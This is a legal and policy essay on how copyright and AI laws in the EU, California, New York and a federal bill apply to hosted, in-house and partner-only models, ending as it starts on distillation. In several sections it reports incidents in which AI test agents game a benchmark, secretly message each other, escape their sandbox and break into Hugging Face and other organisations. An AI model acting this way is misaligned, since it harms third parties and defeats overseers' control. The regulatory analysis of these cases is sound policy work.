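The Supreme Court's ruling also created uncertainty for cloud companies. It rejected the approach behind the Cablevision decision, which looked at each transmission separately, but did not say whether remote recorders were still legal. The majority tried to limit the ruling's effect by suggesting that a service would probably not be performing "to the public" if it streamed works back to people who already owned or possessed them. It left open the case of customers who paid mainly for storage. This gave some reassurance to people who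 kept purchased films on a rented server, but less to companies that recorded broadcasts for their customers.

Scalia predicted that courts would need years, perhaps decades, to sort out which automated services the new test covered. He was probably too pessimistic. *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) concerned a company that hosted online discussion groups. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the older rule about deliberate action had survived. Other services therefore kept most of the protection he feared they would lose, though only after more litigation.

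### A broad duty and a narrow licence

After losing, Aereo argued that if it was so much like a cable system, it should be able to use the cable licence, according to Mondaq's *Fox v. Aereokiller*. A rival, FilmOn, made the same argument and in July 2015 persuaded George Wu, a federal judge in California, according to WilmerHale's *Did Aereo Open the Door to Compulsory Licenses* (2016). Most other courts disagreed, and so did the Copyright Office, which had repeatedly said that internet services were not cable systems. CommLawBlog's *FilmOn X Loses in Latest Bid to Be a Cable System* (2017) lists the decisions.

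In *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017), the Ninth Circuit reversed Wu's decision. The judges found section 111 ambiguous and deferred to the Copyright Office. The section mentions wires, cables and "other communications channels", which they took to mean other local methods of transmission. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. Aereokiller, LLC* (2017), they also reasoned that Congress had created the licence to help a young cable industry bring television to isolated communities, and that a service able to send programmes around the world did not need that help.

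The Act's duty to get permission applied to internet services automatically because Congress had defined it by result, but the cheap way to get permission did not, because Congress had written it for a particular industry. This combination protects copyright owners, but it also favours established companies over new ones that offer viewers much the same thing. Satellite companies had faced a similar difficulty, and Congress gave them their own licences in 1988 and 1999. Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014, five months after the Supreme Court's decision.

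## Hosted models under European and American AI law

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all cover models that stay on the developer's servers, and the EU requires more of some hosted models than of comparable downloadable ones. By contrast, a company can host a GPL program without sharing its source code, because users don't receive a copy. If AI laws likewise applied only when a developer handed over weights, most of the leading commercial models would be exempt, since API customers don't receive a copy of the model. The two state laws do have a gap, which arises when a developer that started with an API later publishes the weights.

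### Placing a model on the EU market

Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Three definitions in the Act determine when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set them out:

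- Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time (Article 3(9)).
- Making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays (Article 3(10)).
- A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that firms can build into many products, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (Article 3(63)).

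The word "use" matters most for an API, because API customers can use the model but cannot distribute it. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists APIs as one way of placing a model on the market, along with software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies.

A developer could still argue that it supplies only answers, but it would probably lose. In its favor, the Act uses terms from EU product law, and the Blue Guide, the Commission's general manual on that law, links making a product available to a transfer of ownership, possession or another property right. An API customer gets none of these rights to the model. Recitals also cannot override the articles of an EU law. But Recital 97 doesn't contradict the articles, since Article 3(10) covers supply for use as well as for distribution, and courts often consult recitals when an article allows two readings.

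The Commission's guidelines go further than the recital. Their nine examples of placing a model on the market also include offering it through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own computers, building it into a web chatbot or a mobile app, and some internal uses. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Recital 97 also supports the Commission's position on chatbots, since under it a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own product and offers that product.

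This wording is about as broad as the phrase "any device or process" in American copyright law, which covered Aereo's tiny antennas. Congress could not have named internet streaming in 1976, but the EU's legislators could mention APIs because these were already an ordinary way to sell access to a model when the AI Act was finished in 2024. A form of delivery that nobody has thought of yet would have to fit the Act's general wording.

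### What providers must do, and when

Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

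For models with systemic risk, the first duty can arise long before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and under the guidelines it should estimate the model's training compute before the main training run starts. In the Commission's view, the model's lifecycle begins with that run and includes all the provider's later work on the model. The provider must assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Moving the model from public download to an API does not end or restart the provider's duties.

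As a side effect, this broad definition of a single model can give updated versions of older models more time to comply. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies the later date to such a model's whole lifecycle. Suppose a company launched a model in June 2025 and has kept improving it without repeating the main training run. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the 2026 version is the same model and keeps the 2027 deadline. A competitor that launched its first model in September 2025 had to comply immediately. Providers of hosted models benefit most, since they can keep updating a model without asking anyone to install a new copy.

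### The exemption for open-source models

The Act exempts some openly released models from three duties: preparing technical documentation, providing information to firms that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. The reasoning is that a model anyone can inspect is already fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms this for the summary. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

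To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences limited to research and licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. On this reading, Llama models would not qualify, although Meta calls them open source.

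The developer also must not charge for the model. A developer that offers its model only on its own website does not qualify if it charges for access or funds the site through advertising. It can still qualify if it sells optional services, such as premium versions or support, alongside weights that anyone can download for free.

For example, suppose two American companies each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough for the Commission to treat it as a general-purpose model in most cases, but only a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. One company publishes its weights under a qualifying licence, and the other sells access through an API. The first must adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The second must also prepare both kinds of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. If the first company withdrew its weights and offered later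 versions only through an API, it would take on these three extra duties for those versions, whereas the same move reduces a company's duties under the GPL.

Under the exemption, a developer that irreversibly publishes its model's weights has fewer duties than one that keeps the ability to fix its model. This is defensible for models of this size, because the duties concern transparency and published weights provide some of it. It would be a poor rule for dangerous models, but the Act denies the exemption to models with systemic risk.

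### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer may stay out of the EU and still have its model sold there as part of another company's product. Suppose a Canadian firm builds a legal research tool on an American developer's model and sells the tool in France. According to the Commission's guidelines, the model is on the EU market once the tool is, and the American developer is normally the model's provider, even if it dealt only with the Canadian firm.

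This changes if the developer has ruled out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", any distribution or use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for that market. The Canadian firm then becomes the model's provider and has all of a provider's obligations.

The firm may be unable to do much of what the rule requires. It did not train the model and may not know what the developer trained it on, so it can hardly summarise the training content. If it uses the model through an API, it cannot examine the weights either. It would need the developer's cooperation, but a developer that has just excluded the EU has little reason to help. In practice the rule works mainly as a deterrent, because a careful firm will choose another model or keep its product out of the EU.

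A partial exclusion probably doesn't shift the duties. In 2024 Meta declined to license its image-processing Llama 3.2 models to individuals and companies based in the EU, but the terms let people there use products containing those models. Because the terms do not exclude products meant for the EU market, Meta would probably remain the provider under the guidelines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

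Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On its help site for the Act, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and may use its formal powers if discussions are not enough.

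Withdrawal would be far more effective against a hosted model than against weights that people have already downloaded.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler adds that the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

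Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
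- how they monitor a model's use once the public has it.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

The safety questions about theft and monitoring are good evidence that the Commission regards hosted models as covered, because they would make little sense if the Act covered only downloadable models. Theft is a concern mainly when the developer has not released the weights, and a developer can monitor use only if requests pass through its own servers or a partner's.

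Many large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code. Other providers must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office's requests to the two companies concerned incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during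 testing. That doubt concerns models still held within the developer, not those that customers use through an API.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the word "deploy" where EU law refers to "placing on the market". SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York amended the RAISE Act in March to bring it closer to SB 53, and enforcement starts in January 2027. Both state laws cover only "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they apply to far fewer models than the EU's rules.

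The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". California defines the term the same way. Any one of the four purposes is enough, so the definition covers both downloadable weights, which allow all four, and API access, which usually allows only use and combination with other software.

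With a chatbot, a developer could argue slightly more plausibly that it made a product available but not the model, because users receive a finished product and may not know which model is behind it. Unlike the EU's guidelines, neither law names chatbots. But a person who types a question and gets the model's answer is using the model in any ordinary sense, and New York's definition does not require direct access.

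Under the definition's one exception, a developer does not deploy a model by giving a third party access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its safety report before outside testers could begin the work the report is supposed to describe. The word "primary" will cause arguments about business partners who test a model while using it for their own work.

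A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Many developers already publish a "system card" for each new model, which is sufficient if it includes these items. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the reports required by the two states identical.

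The other main duties do not depend on deployment:

- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan must cover decisions to deploy as well as internal use.
- **Incident reports.** Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.
- **Registration.** New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement identifying itself and its main owners. California has no such rule.

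A company's exposure to penalties depends more on its size than on its delivery model. New York's penalties for failing to publish a report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish the basic report, but it faces no fine under the penalty clause if it doesn't.

### The FRONTIER Act

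A bill in Congress would create a federal version of these duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

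The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" almost exactly as New York does, with the same exception for development and evaluation. It would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or one with a "substantial modification". A developer that had to keep a deployment confidential for security reasons could delay publication, but only if it gave the report to the Commerce Department by the time the deployment began.

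The bill's main addition is a definition of "substantial modification", which the New York law leaves undefined. New York requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under the bill, a change in how a developer deploys a model would be a substantial modification if the change is significant and makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives three examples: letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

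This definition covers changes in delivery unusually well, but it is less clear about changes to the model itself. Suppose a developer trains a hosted model for several more months, making it much better at finding software flaws, and offers it through the same API at the same price. Arguably, the developer has not changed how it deploys the model. It would probably have to call the result a new model, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications. Even so, Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about capabilities.

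The definition is also partly circular. A change requires a new report only if it requires a risk assessment, and at first the developer would judge whether one is needed.

The bill's penalties are stricter than New York's. They apply to frontier developers of any size and can be up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that publishes a report 90 days late could owe $90 million.

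### One model, released three ways

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It publishes the weights in January, opens an API in April and launches a chatbot in July, all in both the EU and the United States. The model stays the same. The table assumes that New York's law is already in force.

| Step | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
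|---|---|---|---|
| January: weights | Places the model on the market. All provider duties apply, with no open-source exemption because of systemic risk | Deploys the model. Transparency report due | Deploys the model. Transparency report due |
| April: API | Same model and same duties. The company updates its documents and risk assessment | No new report, because the model is neither new nor modified | New report if the API brings a significant change, such as a fine-tuning service, that calls for a risk assessment |
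| July: chatbot | Same duties for the model. The chatbot must also tell users that they are dealing with AI | No new report, for the same reason | New report if the chatbot adds a feature that calls for a risk assessment |

The January entries would be the same if the company had opened the API or launched the chatbot before releasing the weights. Either step would have placed the model on the EU market and counted as deployment in both states.

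The chatbot's extra duty in the EU began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Because the company provides both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. If another firm had built the chatbot, a national authority would normally supervise it, and the AI Office would still supervise the model.

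### From an API to published weights

A developer therefore cannot avoid these laws by offering a model through an API instead of as a download. The gap in the state laws appears when the developer takes the same steps in the opposite order.

A developer might open a model's API in January and publish its weights in July. It must publish a report in January, which may describe a model that refuses dangerous requests, filters around that model, and staff who watch for misuse. Publishing the weights changes the risk a great deal, but the model is neither new nor modified, so on the most natural reading neither state requires a second report. The only public assessment would then rest on protections that anyone with a copy of the weights can remove.

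The company would still have some duties in July. Its safety framework must cover how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model, and a large developer that ignores its framework can face a penalty. The company could also choose to treat the release of weights as a substantial modification. But both safeguards depend partly on what the company wrote in its framework, and neither guarantees that the public will see a new assessment.

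New York may be able to fix this without new legislation. According to Morrison Foerster, the office that will administer the law can impose additional reporting or publication requirements. The office is in a stronger position than the Federal Reserve was with nonbank banks, because the law already covers the company in this example and the office would only need to request another report.

In the EU, the company would have to reconsider the risks before publishing the weights, because the Commission expects thorough assessments before key decisions in a model's lifecycle. The FRONTIER Act addresses this most directly by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. If Congress passed the Act and the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, as it almost certainly would for a model this capable, the company would need to publish a new report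 by July.

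## Models used only inside a company or by chosen partners

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. The agents ran on two models, the commercial product GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the research model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". A law can attach a duty to the publication of a hosted model's weights because that is a public event, but a model that stays inside the company may never produce such an event.

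### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were largely trying to cheat by finding solutions elsewhere. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the unsolved 198. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach production servers, some private data and four private code repositories.

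The internal model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, for research.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but those on call said there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

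Companies have ordinary reasons to keep models in-house, so they don't appear to be doing it to avoid the rules. They need to test a model before selling it, and an unfinished model may already be useful to their engineers. Matteo Pistillo's legal commentary, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Most such models reach the market eventually, and the law then applies to them. The harder cases are models that haven't been released yet and models that never will be.

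### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

Article 2(1), which sets the scope of the AI Act, treats AI systems and AI models differently. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. The Act applies to a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. The rules on systems therefore probably apply to an in-house coding agent used by a company's staff in Dublin. It is much less clear that the rules on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, apply to the model inside it.

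Pistillo describes two ways they might. One is a wide reading of "placing on the market", under which a company that gives its staff a model to work with is arguably supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines offer some support, because they list use "for internal processes" among their examples of market placement. But Pistillo concedes that this reading leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and that few people would ordinarily call a company's own staff a market.

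Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. It depends on Recital 97 and has three steps:

1. A company connects its model to tools, files and computing power, which makes the model part of an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU begin to use that system for its intended purpose, so the company has put it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

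A model can do little useful work on its own, so nearly every internal model that matters would meet the first condition. Pistillo also argues against excluding internal general-purpose models from the Act, because the Act would then still apply to in-house systems built on narrower and weaker models, but not to the most capable ones.

The opposing reading is that the difference in Article 2(1) is deliberate. The legislators included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models. Their definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the Hugging Face case, concludes that these definitions together leave unreleased research models outside the Act, and calls this a structural gap.

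Recital 97 also limits the duties, which helps the opposing side. They should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that summarises meeting notes, but probably not one that sorts job applications or writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot. The limit therefore narrows Pistillo's second route but does not rule it out. The route's main weakness is that it relies on a recital, which cannot override an article.

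### Exemptions for research and testing

Even if the Act generally covers internal models, two provisions might exempt many of them. One, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 contrasts this research with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither term.

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which similarly distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Scientific research under REACH takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train with a deliberate defect, to study that defect, would be scientific. A model that a company uses to get more out of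 its training chips would be product-oriented, so the exemption would not apply.

The analogy has problems, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly a scientific project, but it is a large one. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that description, Article 2(6) could exempt much of AI companies' in-house work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because basic research may improve the next commercial model.

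Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when internal use begins, but no clear line separates late testing from early use.

OpenAI was testing the model involved in the Hugging Face incident when the agents broke out, which supports applying the exemption. But employees also used the model for internal research, which could mean that OpenAI had already put it into service. In that case, the Act would apply only if some of that use was in the EU.

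How a model was trained could also affect whether the duties apply to it. A week after the break-in, agents running on another unreleased model gained control of part of OpenAI's network. OpenAI says that model is from the same family as Astra, its next model at the time, but had different later training. If the unreleased model shares its main training run with one that OpenAI sells, the Commission would count the two as a single model. The duties for the commercial version might then extend to the unreleased one, whatever a court decides about internal use.

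In September, after OpenAI had published its report, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models a company never releases, so companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Andrš adds that the question is especially important if AI systems come to build new versions of themselves, since much of that work would happen internally. Only a court can settle the matter, but a serious risk of being covered already gives a company's lawyers a reason to prepare.

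EU officials have been more confident in public, saying that regulators already have the tools they need, though legal experts question how far those powers extend, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Soares wrote a few days after Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The office is evidently following internal use, but the briefing does not settle whether the Act covers it.

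The dispute affects which incidents companies must report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for future incidents. The strongest basis for requiring a report of this break-in is the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. If only an unreleased model had taken part, the Commission might have had to establish that the Act covered it before insisting on a report.

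### What California and New York require

Both states' laws mention internal use explicitly, which avoids most of this dispute. For large developers of frontier models, Kwon and Casper list these duties:

- **A framework.** The published safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
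- **Periodic summaries.** The developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- **Incident reports.** A report of a critical safety incident must say whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it.

Neither law requires a public transparency report until an outsider gets access to the model. The public can therefore read how a company manages internal risk in general, but not what it found when it assessed a particular internal model.

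Neither statute defines "extensively", so a developer could choose whichever measure suits it. If 20 researchers at one company run 10,000 agents around the clock, while 5,000 office staff at another each ask a model a few questions a week, the second company has more users but the first probably runs the greater risk. OpenAI could have said that only a small number of people used its internal model, although the model ran many agents in training and tests. However, the word affects only the review before internal use begins. The framework must address risk from internal use of any extent, and the summaries must also address that risk if the developer has assessed it.

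A more serious limit of the incident-reporting duty is its high threshold. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law covered the kind of activity involved, but its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents can break into another company and take its data without meeting that definition.

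### Three gaps, tested against the July incident

Kwon and Casper examined the rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three weaknesses: unclear scope, assessments tied to a single point in time, and regulators' lack of information. Since then, the Commission has gained its enforcement powers and New York has amended its law. The Hugging Face incident also provides a practical test.

California and New York have largely solved the scope problem for large developers, while the EU has not. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a different problem. It would require developers of very large models to give the federal government code, training data and weights on request. But its main sanction is to ban developers from deploying a model until they comply, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model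 in-house would therefore have little to lose by refusing.

Assessments of in-house models go out of date quickly because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools every day without releasing it. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to update their reports on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools or computing power. But each company decides what is material, so it could classify each in a series of small changes as minor even if together they transformed the model. The states also require a regular summary, but they too let each company define which changes to a model require new disclosures.

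If OpenAI had sent California a summary on 30 June, the timing would have been nearly ideal, because agents had been reaching the internet without permission for more than a month and the break-in was 11 days away. But the summary could have warned the state only if its writers knew what the team had seen in May, and more frequent reports would not have ensured that they did. OpenAI says that even the leaders who handled the outage in early July were unaware of how significant the agents' messages were.

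The Commission's new powers have only partly closed the gap in what regulators know about internal models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release. Officials can use that power only if they know a model exists. Under the code of practice, a company must submit its detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that when a model stays in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. New York's register will identify the large developers, but not the models they run internally.

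GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers, AI developers and the companies whose systems the agents had entered. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but a Commission spokesperson later confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report does not prove a violation. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

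Outside investigators also depend on the company. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

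### Claude Mythos Preview and selected partners

Some models are shared outside the company, but only with chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

Under California's definition, this looks like deployment because Anthropic made the model available to third parties, its partners, for use. The exception for evaluation does not apply, because a partner that searches its own programs for flaws is evaluating the programs, not the model. The number of partners makes no difference. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, which could have served as the transparency report.

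However, California's law may not have applied to Mythos Preview, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the law's compute threshold. If Mythos Preview did too, Anthropic had no duty under that law to publish anything about it, even though the company considered the model too dangerous for general release. New York's law uses the same definition and threshold.

The EU's lower compute threshold makes it more likely that such a model counts as posing systemic risk, but the developer's duties depend on where its partners use the model. The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers, so if even one partner used Mythos Preview in its business in the EU, Anthropic would have placed the model on the market there and would have all of a provider's duties. Giving access to partners that used it only in the United States would not place it on the EU market. A multinational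 with engineers in New York and Paris is a harder case, and a developer that wanted to stay out of the EU would have to bar the Paris office from using the model.

An American partner could also use the model to repair a program and then sell the program in the EU. The program would not contain the model, so this sale would not place the model on the market. Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, and repaired code might qualify as output. But that provision concerns systems, so it does not automatically impose the duties for general-purpose models.

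The table compares four levels of access. The entries in the last column apply if the developer is large, the model is above the states' compute threshold and the New York law is already in force.

| Who uses the model | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, only to test it | Probably exempt as testing, unless the model is a version of one already on the market | No public report; the framework must still address risk from internal use |
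| Staff, for everyday work | Covered on Pistillo's reading if they use it in the EU; disputed | No public report; the developer must also review its risk assessment before extensive use |
| Outside experts, to evaluate it | Probably exempt as testing, with the same exception | Not deployment if evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Selected organisations, for their own work | On the market once one of them uses it in the EU | Deployment, so a public report is due |

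The public learns much more once even one outside organisation uses the model for its own work. In principle, this gives a company a reason to keep a dangerous model entirely in-house instead of letting a few partners use it for defence. The effect is probably small, because producing a transparency report is a small burden compared with the benefit of what partners may pay or the flaws they may find.

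### Should research have lighter duties?

Developers run many experiments for every model they release, and most lead nowhere. Kwon and Casper accept that a narrow research exemption could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments, and that detailed reports could expose trade secrets if they leaked. Safety research would suffer in particular, because researchers deliberately train models with hidden goals to learn how to detect them, and companies switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. If each such test required a full risk report, they might run fewer.

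Kwon and Casper reply that developers already take precautions with the models they sell, and could take the same ones with comparable models they use in-house. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines routinely handle confidential information. The existing state duties also apply to only a few very large companies, which can manage the paperwork more easily than a university could.

The Hugging Face incident weakens the case for fully exempting tests. The Free Software Foundation could defend private changes to a program as the user's own business, but OpenAI's private test harmed another company. REACH, the chemicals regulation in Pistillo's comparison, treats laboratory research more leniently if the laboratory controls people's exposure to the substance. OpenAI intended to run its test under controlled conditions but failed. The same principle would excuse a small, well-contained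 experiment from most documentation, but not from the duties to contain the model, monitor it and report an escape.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that stop a model from attempting an attack, since it wanted to know whether the attack would work. But monitoring need not interfere with such a test, because an alarm can alert staff without blocking the model's actions. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards around its commercial products would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe.

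## Distillation and the counting of training compute

California and New York require large developers to manage the risks of models they use only in-house, but only if a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Distillation, or training a new model on an older one's outputs, weakens any rule with such a threshold. The laws mostly count the compute the developer used to train the new model, although much of what that model learned came from compute that someone else had used to train the older one.

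### Probabilities and plain text

A language model writes by choosing one token after another. For each possible next token *i*, it calculates a score *zᵢ*, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the standard form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out in 2015, the developer first divides every score by a number *T*, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

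Suppose the older model, the teacher, is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a score of 6, Sydney 4 and Melbourne 2. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes it easier to see that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Melbourne, which helps show how the teacher generalises.

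The new model, the student, produces its own probabilities *qᵢ* for the same tokens. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

L = α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ(T) · log[pᵢ(T) / qᵢ(T)] + (1 − α) · [−log q_correct(1)]

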